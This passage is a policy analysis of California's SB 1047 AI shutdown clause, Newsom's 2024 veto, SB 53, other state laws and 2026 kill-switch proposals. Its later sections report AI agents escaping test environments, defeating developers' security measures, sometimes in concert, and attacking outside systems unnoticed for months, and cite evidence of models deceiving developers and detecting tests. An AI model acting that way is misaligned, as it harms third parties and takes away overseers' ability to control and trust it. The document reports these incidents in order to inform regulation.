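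### What the message argues

Newsom's veto message does not explicitly mention the shutdown requirement. It describes the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" from developers of large models and from "those providing the computing power", which covers the shutdown duties of both developers and cluster operators. The phrase "controlling this fast-moving technology" refers to what the public might believe about regulation, not to shutting down models.

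Newsom's main question was whether the law should select AI systems by the cost and computation needed to develop them or by their actual risks. He argued that a law confined to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", and that it might also hold back useful innovation. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

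Wiener replied that Newsom was saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both complaints can be true if the danger depends mainly on how people use a model, because a size threshold then covers harmless uses of large models and misses harmful uses of small ones. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), sent three weeks earlier, had made the same argument, calling the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow".

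Newsom accepted much of the case for acting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he would not accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The message does not define that phrase, which presumably means a study of how quickly models are improving and what dangers follow. His examples of the right approach were guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, and the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

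In his veto message, Newsom chose not to raise the shutdown clause, although the Chamber of Commerce had objected to it in the first paragraph of its letter. This does not mean that he approved of the clause, since he did not discuss audits, penalties, incident reports or whistleblowers either.

### Testing the reasons against the shutdown clause

The objection to regulating models by size also concerns which companies would have needed a shutdown capability. Suppose a company spends $5 million training a model that designs proteins. SB 1047 would not have required the company to be able to shut that model down, however dangerous it proved. The state could not have closed this gap by regulation, because the bill allowed the $100 million minimum training cost to change only with inflation.

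Newsom was right that the clause left out small models, but that is a reason to extend it, which would have cost a small company little if it ran its model on its own servers. The gap also matters less for shutdown than for testing. The best reason for the clause was the fear that a model would act on its own, and in 2024 that fear was mostly about the largest general-purpose models. Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model. His word "specialized" suggests something like a biology tool, which a person could misuse without anyone losing control of it.

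Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies better to the shutdown clause for a reason he did not give. People who heard that California required an off switch for powerful AI might have assumed that it worked on every copy, but it would not have worked on copies that people outside the company had downloaded, whatever the size of the model.

Newsom's objection about deployment has little bearing on the shutdown clause. Suppose one model answers an airline's customers and also helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, and both services run on the developer's servers. The developer needs the same capability to stop either service, and requiring that capability sets no standard for how the airline uses the model. A rule based on uses would also not have covered the training run, when the model has no customers yet. The setting matters when a developer shuts a model down,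 because the hospital would suffer more than the airline. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure.

The demand for evidence is more persuasive. In 2024 nobody could point to a model that had needed a full shutdown, so a study of where capabilities were heading could have helped show whether the state needed the clause and for which models. Lofgren also complained, in a letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were underdeveloped. That complaint, like a similar one from Anthropic, is a much stronger argument against the testing duties than against the shutdown duty.

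Newsom's view that the state should act before a catastrophe also supports cheap precautions, and the shutdown clause was one of the cheaper ones for a company with its own servers. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and the clause did not prescribe a method that might become outdated.

### Did the message give the real reasons?

Several commentators doubted that Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons. thezvi argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill, and offered three other explanations: worry about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, blamed lobbyists. Michael Cohen pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. thezvi found only one person, Dean Ball, who thought at least some of the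 message was sincere. These are all inferences from Newsom's behaviour, and none depends on the shutdown clause.

The doubters' best evidence is what Newsom said on 17 September at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. He worried then that the bill would do too much. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." The law firm Covington & Burling reported that he expected a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". His veto message mentions innovation in only part of a sentence.

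The change was only partial, however. At Dreamforce, Newsom had already distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and called some other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". Both remarks fit the veto message, in which he favored rules about known risks and particular uses. He may have believed what he wrote but left out the reason that mattered most to him.

Newsom's remark about open source is the most likely link between the shutdown clause and the veto. Li and Lofgren had both argued that a kill switch would deter people from building on published models. But opponents also said the bill would make publishers liable for what others did with their models, and that complaint had a stronger basis in the final text. It is unclear from Newsom's reported remarks which objection he had in mind.

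Reporters also looked at Newsom's ties to the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. The money shows that these companies and donors had access to him, but not what they got for it. In 2024 he also signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two technology trade groups. Newsom told the newspaper that the decision on a bill like SB 1047 "depends on who the last person on the call was".

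### The calls for a veto

Some of the strongest pressure came from Newsom's own party. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked him to veto the bill if it reached him. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move into state politics. The members argued in their letter that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call, and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and neglected present harms such as deepfakes.

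Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). She later urged Newsom not to sign it, to protect innovation (Fortune, 2024). Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, but Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that her position had nothing to do with elections. Her published criticisms were about California's place in AI generally and did not single out the shutdown requirement.

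Lofgren did single out the shutdown clause in her 7 August letter to Wiener, warning that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models". Twelve days later, after Wiener had told her that she had misread the clause, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas, with a copy to Newsom. They still opposed the amended bill, but their letter does not mention shutdown. They argued that the federal government should control the physical tools needed to make weapons, and that Californians could still get a dangerous open model over the internet if it were published in another state.

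In her first letter, Lofgren supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words in his veto message to describe the purpose of the federal guidance. This may be a coincidence, or his staff may have drawn on the arguments circulating in Congress. The message includes her argument about evidence but not her argument about kill switches.

Business groups sent Newsom at least four letters asking for a veto, and only the one from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies mentioned shutdown. It repeated the Chamber's earlier argument to the Assembly about cloud customers' privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote about open-source models and small businesses. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) argued that no standards yet existed for measuring the risks, and recommended leaving the work to the federal AI Safety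 Institute, which Newsom later cited. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups complained that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse" and that the harms were "entirely theoretical". NetChoice had warned elsewhere that the shutdown clause would let competitors shut down each other's work, but the joint letter left this out.

### The calls to sign

Supporters who wrote to Newsom rarely argued for the shutdown clause. On 7 August, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to him and the legislature's leaders. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They warned about companies building AI agents that act without human direction but did not mention the clause. They gave their strongest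 endorsement to the whistleblower protections.

The few supporters who discussed shutdown were answering critics. The Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024), which introduces a joint letter with four other groups, says the kill switch would not significantly hinder operations or deter people from using open-source technology. Gandhi, replying to the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*, wrote that the requirement covered only models within the original developer's control. Brookings reviewed the dispute over the kill switch and advised Newsom to judge the bill by its text.

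These answers were accurate about the final bill, but they explained only why the shutdown clause would do little harm. A governor who read them would have learned almost nothing about the emergency the clause was meant for. Wiener had made that emergency harder to explain in his August reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, by writing that "Terminator" risks were not the focus of the bill. He emphasised pathogens and cyberattacks, which often would not require a full shutdown.

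More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others in entertainment signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The newspaper's editorial board and Elon Musk also supported it.

### Replies to the veto

Senator Scott Wiener answered the veto message in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He also said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. This second point is stronger, because the size threshold had been in the bill for months and lawmakers could have debated a different one. But changing from a law about models to a law about uses would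 have meant starting again.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble". Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the technology industry's power and said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that 80 per cent of voters nationally supported the bill. CALÓ News (2024) cited a poll in which 59 per cent of California voters supported it. Neither Wiener nor the sponsors defended the shutdown clause or complained about losing it.

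Opponents thanked Newsom in similarly general terms. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and come from the federal government. CalChamber (2024) said the bill would have stifled innovation.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not. The bill's final Senate vote of 30–9 exceeded the 27 votes needed, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the required 54.

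### What Newsom set up instead

On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), named three people who would help lead the state's work on "workable guardrails". They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to provide the analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks that Newsom said the bill lacked. Encode AI gives the group's formal name as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

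Newsom also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. The office was already working with AI companies on risks to energy supplies. Newsom directed it to study water systems in the coming year and communications soon after. These studies might show how an attack could happen, but they would not give anyone a way to stop a model.

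Newsom's office counted 17 AI bills that he had signed in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes, training data and digital copies of actors. Only SB 942, the labelling bill that also requires developers to revoke licences, is similar to the shutdown clause. Newsom was therefore willing to make developers withdraw a system from a particular customer for a particular misuse, the kind of rule he favoured in his veto message.

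Li's appointment is the clearest connection between the clause and what followed. She had been the clause's best-known critic, and thezvi took her role as a sign that the investors who opposed the bill had won Newsom over. The governor's office presented the group's work as continuing a partnership that began with his 2023 executive order, and Li's statement called for scientific evidence without mentioning SB 1047. The group's report came out in 2025 and influenced a new bill from Wiener, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require a shutdown capability.

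## Why did later state laws leave the clause out?

SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans but does not require them to be able to shut down a model. For a few weeks in 2025, the bill contained a much milder version of the clause, which would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but lawmakers dropped it. The legislature's analysts explained why SB 53 had no shutdown mandate, but nobody explained why lawmakers removed the disclosure requirement. The Assembly probably cut it when trimming the bill to satisfy industry critics.

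### What Newsom's advisers recommended

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report sets out eight principles, none of which requires developers to be able to stop a model. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies would publish more about their models and safety practices, outside evaluators would check those claims, the law would protect employees who reported dangers, and developers would report harmful incidents. The report does not argue for or against any particular bill. Scott Singer, one of its two lead writers, said when it came out that it avoided some of SB 1047's more divisive provisions, such as the kill switch, so the omission was probably deliberate.

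Nine days after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) had given similar advice in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, urging supporters of regulation to apply the lessons of SB 1047 to their next efforts. Ian Klaus later joined the report's writing group.

The group's evidence supports the shutdown clause better than its recommendations do. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, evidence that people might lose control of AI models had grown since the veto. Recent models had shown signs of deceiving their developers, and could often detect when someone was testing them, so tests might underestimate the harm the models could do once released. The report considered these effects benign so far, but they strengthen the case for the clause as a fallback, and its supporters had little such evidence in 2024.

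The paper called the existing evidence on the gravest risks inconclusive and therefore recommended policies that would produce more. Like Newsom's demand for evidence, that uncertainty is a better reason to delay testing rules than to delay a shutdown duty.

One of the report's historical cases is a program that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in 1988 to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself far more than he intended and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, and he could not shut it off. The report concluded that designers should build security in early and that policymakers should act before the opportunity passes. The case is also a good argument for not releasing a program without a way to stop it, although the 2024 clause would not have helped Morris much, because his program was running on other people's machines.

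### The disclosure that lasted seven weeks

SB 53 began in early 2025 mainly as a whistleblower protection bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July Wiener expanded it to require published safety protocols, a transparency report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents. The 8 July text required a developer to describe how it would respond to an incident involving a model under its control, including whom it would notify and when, but it did not mention shutdown.

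The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding shutdown to that description at its hearing on 16 July, and Wiener agreed. The protocol would have had to state "whether the large developer has the ability to promptly shut down copies" of the models it owned and controlled. The committee's analysts called this "a disclosure requirement only" and contrasted it with SB 1047. A developer could have complied by publishing a statement that it had no such ability.

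The wording was narrower than the 2024 definition in two respects:

- The developer had to own the model as well as control the copy. If Alder, the imaginary company from earlier sections, ran a copy of another company's published model on its servers, it would control that copy but might not own the model.
- The passage was about copies of models and did not mention training runs, which the 2024 definition listed first.

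The analysts limited the disclosure to models under the developer's control because, they wrote, nobody can fully shut down an open-weight model "under any circumstance". That is true only of downloaded copies. The amendment as drafted would still have covered copies that the publisher ran on its own servers.

This disclosure would have cost developers little and been moderately useful. In 2024 neither side had established which companies could quickly stop all copies of their models, and lawmakers deciding whether to require that capability would have wanted to know. The disclosures would also have had some legal weight, because the July bill banned materially false statements about how a developer managed catastrophic risk. A company that knowingly claimed a capability it lacked could have paid up to $100,000 if the violation endangered nobody, and up to $1 million for a first violation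 that created a material risk of death or catastrophe. From 2030, outside auditors would have checked whether developers were following their protocols.

PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists the later versions of the bill, dated 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The passage on shutdown had been removed by 5 September. The corresponding item then read only "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and the developer had to describe only how it "approaches" this, whereas the July text had required "specific detail".

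The committee held a second hearing on 11 September because the Assembly had substantially amended the bill on the floor, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The staff paper for that hearing, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, the Assembly had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

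The list does not include the shutdown disclosure, but "simplifying disclosure requirements" is the closest item and probably covered its removal. In a joint letter that the analysts reprinted in part, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for changing "the level of detail required" in the safety plans, which supports that reading. The groups do not mention shutdown in the reprinted passages, so they may have objected to the number of required details without caring much about this one.

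The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, according to FastDemocracy. Sixteen Assembly members had voted against SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### A company without a switch under SB 1047 and SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but without the $100 million minimum cost. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement for developers. It also omits the one for operators of computing clusters, since it places no duties on them.

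Suppose Alder has $2 billion in annual revenue, spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, and has never built a way to stop every copy of it. The table compares Alder's position under the two texts.

| Event | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder starts training without a shutdown capability | A violation, for which the Attorney General could seek an injunction | No violation |
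| A year passes without an accident | An auditor must list the failure, and a senior officer must sign a statement on compliance | Alder must review its framework, which need not mention shutdown |
| The model deletes customers' files, and Alder takes three days to stop it | A penalty of up to $20 million if the missing capability caused some of the damage | No penalty for the missing capability |
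| The same thing happens again | A penalty of up to $60 million | No penalty for the missing capability |

Alder would probably not have to report the deleted files under SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July version also counted property damage, but the September amendments removed that. Property damage alone now counts only if it exceeds $1 billion and comes from a kind of conduct the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control. If the faulty model injured somebody, Alder would have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Alder could be fined up to $1 million for failing to report the incident, but the law sets no penalty for being unable to stop the model.

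SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one situation. If Alder's framework falsely states that the company can shut down all its copies within an hour, Alder has failed to comply with its framework and has probably also made a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation even if nothing has gone wrong. Under SB 1047, a developer would have owed a civil penalty only after some harm or an imminent threat.

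This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. Alder can avoid the penalty by leaving shutdown out of its framework, or by removing the promise later and publishing a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have required every protocol to describe the conditions for a full shutdown, so a company could not have left the subject out. The $1 million penalty is also small for these companies, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold.

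A start-up could be exempt from almost all of this under SB 53. If Alder had raised its $200 million from investors and had only $50 million in annual revenue, it would have to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it would not need a framework. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so the start-up would have needed the same shutdown capability as a company the size of Google.

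### New York, Illinois and Montana

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without a shutdown duty, even though the act was considerably tougher than California's SB 53 in other ways. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the two were similar in their published safety protocols and definitions of risk, but the RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its penalties were also much larger, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

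In October 2025, the bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul, who could ask for amendments as a condition of signing (MultiState, 2025). She signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

The Illinois bill under discussion in 2025 took the same approach. Bommasani and colleagues grouped it with New York's as a proposal for companies to adopt and publish safety protocols for the most severe risks, with yearly outside audits.

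Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers. As introduced, it would also have required companies that let AI run critical infrastructure to be able to shut that AI down. This differed from the Californian clause because the duty would have fallen on the company using the AI, such as a power utility, and not on the model's developer. The enacted version instead requires these companies to have a risk management policy, so Montana's lawmakers, like California's, ended up requiring a document where an earlier text had required the ability to shut AI down.

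### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The best-documented reason for the missing mandate is that Wiener and the committee had decided to regulate by disclosure. The July analysts described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and does not prescribe standards for safety plans. According to Brookings, the aim is to begin with structured transparency and build up the evidence that later regulation would need. A duty to have a particular capability does not fit into such a law, but a duty to disclose whether one has it would fit, so this explanation does not account for the missing disclosure requirement.

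The veto clearly influenced the bill as a whole. Wiener's statement to the committee described SB 53 as drawing on the working group that followed the veto, and in the signing announcement (California Governor's Office, 2025) he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom's staff therefore had some say over the text, but neither side published a list of the changes his staff requested. Lawfare also traces SB 53's success to the failure of a bill with mandatory audits and a "kill-switch" shutdown. It is reasonable to infer that Wiener gave up the clause because of the veto, but Newsom's veto message never mentioned shutdown.

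The best explanation for the loss of the disclosure is a wish to win over industry. The September analysts wrote that the bill had been narrowed to meet opposition concerns, but applying that motive to this passage is only an inference. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 a "watered-down" bill meant to avoid "spooking industry critics". Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, told Transformer he was roughly 75 per cent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September.

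Support from a leading laboratory was also valuable to the governor. A commentator quoted by the Times of San Diego (2025) thought that Anthropic's endorsement of a law could help Newsom if he ran for president. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It did not say which mandates it meant, and in 2024 it had not asked the legislature to remove the developers' shutdown duty. The letter is good evidence that dropping mandates in general won support, but it does little to show that the shutdown duty in particular had been an obstacle.

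Open-source developers' objections had a smaller but documented effect. They are evidently why the July committee limited the disclosure to models under the developer's control, and the analysts' reason was that published weights cannot be recalled. But that limit had already answered the objection, so the objection cannot easily explain why the whole passage was dropped. In September the business groups were still complaining that the bill did not account for open-source models and for companies that modify other people's models, but their concern was who would be responsible after a model changed hands. Fei-Fei Li, the kill switch's best-known critic, co-led the working group. Her role may have made its members less willing to consider shutdown, but there is no public evidence that she kept it out.

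The threat of federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, is the weakest explanation. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) noted that Newsom signed SB 53 after Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation. Californian officials were still concerned about preemption. The US House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation in May 2025, and Newsom's office released the working group's report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025). SB 53 also yields to federal law where the two conflict, and lets the state accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of its own.

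The dates also count against preemption as the reason. The US Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, two weeks before the Assembly committee added the shutdown disclosure. The ban was also broad enough to threaten the published frameworks and incident reports as much as a sentence about shutdown. The threat of preemption might have encouraged lawmakers to write a modest law that other states and Congress could copy, but no one in the legislature gave it as a reason for leaving shutdown out.

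It probably also mattered that neither the governor's advisers nor a public campaign supported the shutdown item when the Assembly needed to cut something from a long list of disclosures. In July the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote to the committee with its allies in support of the bill. They argued for safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and matched each to a recommendation by the working group, which had made none on shutdown. In 2024 the sponsors of SB 1047 had mostly defended its shutdown clause by explaining how little it would require.

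## How do the shutdown proposals of 2026 differ from the 2024 clause?

The main proposals of 2026 would let a government order a company to shut down an AI model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models but left them to decide when to do so, unless a court stepped in. In November 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, published recommendations that would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. A bipartisan bill in Congress would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Both proposals followed incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked outside systems.

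### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs or sending requests over the internet, with little human direction. Developers usually test agents in an isolated environment meant to keep those actions from affecting other people's systems.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The agent was OpenAI's and combined a GPT model with an unreleased one, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said in a blog post that it had been measuring its models' hacking skills in an internal evaluation, which prompts them "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The agent was therefore meant to carry out an attack, but presumably not on another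 company. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was strengthening the protections around its training and evaluations. Hugging Face said it had contained the activity, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported other incidents in which agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks. Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), refers to agents that defeated their developers' security measures, sometimes by working together, and hacked other companies "in some instances undetected for months". By November, his office was counting dozens of incidents.

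### Would the 2024 clause have helped?

SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to be able to shut down these models if they were large enough. The duty began before training, and a full shutdown included copies that only the developer's staff used, so being unreleased would not have exempted one of the models. The main uncertainty is whether the models were large enough, because a model might be good at hacking without reaching the bill's thresholds.

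The copy was also under OpenAI's control. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, it acts on other people's machines, but the model normally keeps running on the developer's servers and can be stopped there. A shutdown during the Hugging Face incident would have ended the agent's activity, although it would not have undone any damage or removed any program the agent had left behind.

However, OpenAI presumably did not need a law to end its own test. The harder problem was noticing that the test had gone wrong, which SB 1047's shutdown clause did not address. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to confirm that it is real, and that a person then decides what to do. An agent can do a lot in that time, and far more if it goes unnoticed for months.

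SB 1047 might not have required OpenAI to stop the model, even after the company noticed what the model was doing. The bill's rule against using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The Attorney General could have argued that an evaluation is not reasonable if the model attacks another company. OpenAI's safety protocol might also have required a shutdown, but only if the company had written that condition into it.

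The incidents made the fear of losing control of a model much more credible than it was in 2024, but a missing shutdown capability does not seem to have caused any of them. They support better containment, faster detection and earlier reporting more than they support a shutdown requirement.

### Newsom's order and his expert panel

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to make recommendations, with help from national experts, on whether several changes to state AI law were feasible and likely to work. The order listed four possible requirements:

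- Large developers would have independent verification organisations stationed in their laboratories to carry out regular audits.
- Independent verifiers would check developers' published safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would have a "kill switch", and an independent verification organisation would regularly check that it worked.
- Developers would report a wider range of incidents, including recent losses of control.

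The order placed no duties on AI companies. It requested a kill switch close to the one in the clause Newsom had vetoed, but with regular outside checks that the switch works, which SB 1047 never explicitly required. The order did not address whether the state should be able to order a shutdown, an idea that appeared in the recommendations two months later.

Kuang described the order as a "change of tune" and attributed it to growing public alarm. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) reports a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate. Still, the change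 is consistent with his veto message, in which he had asked for evidence of risk, because he had some by September 2026.

On 23 September he named four experts to advise the agency:

- Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer and a former product leader at Google and Twitter;
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems;
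- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

None of them had led the group that Newsom set up after the 2024 veto, whose report did not recommend a shutdown capability. The order specifically asked about shutdown, so the new panel could hardly avoid it. In *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), Goldman listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

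### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Newsom's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under the proposals, companies would have to write "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed", and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

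Two journalists described the shutdown power slightly differently. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reported that it would apply when companies refuse to act to contain a system. Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported that the system would have to pose an imminent danger and that the developer would have to be unable or unwilling to contain it. A developer that cannot contain its system is a harder case for the law, because ordering it to do so achieves nothing.

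Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republication of Johnson's story, lists a recommendation that developers of large AI systems be required to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. A demonstration is better evidence than a signed statement because it can reveal problems such as a group of servers that the responsible team forgot. A full test on a public service would cut off customers, so developers would probably test a copy that nobody depends on. A verifier would then have to judge whether the result holds for the real service.

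The quality of that evidence would depend on the verifiers, whom AI companies normally choose and pay. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report proposes that the state license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning verifiers to companies. Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish application criteria for verification organisations, so official verification of kill switches could not begin soon even if the Legislature acted immediately.

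Several other recommendations would help the state learn when it needs to act. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

As Newsom's office and Johnson describe the proposal, state officials would order a company to stop its model, and the company's staff would carry out the order. The popular name "kill switch" can wrongly suggest that officials would shut down a model directly. Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 warning that hackers could exploit a kill switch therefore applies no more strongly to this proposal than it did to SB 1047.

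### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, about a week after Hugging Face announced the attack. Under the bill, companies that build the most powerful AI systems would always have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Throttling means slowing a system or limiting how much people can use it.

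A 2026 proposal would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* describes a graded response, from an "initial slow down to a full shutdown". SB 1047 defined only a complete stop, although it did not prevent a developer from doing less. A graded response suits a model that many businesses rely on, because an official could slow it down or restrict its dangerous uses while customers moved to an alternative.

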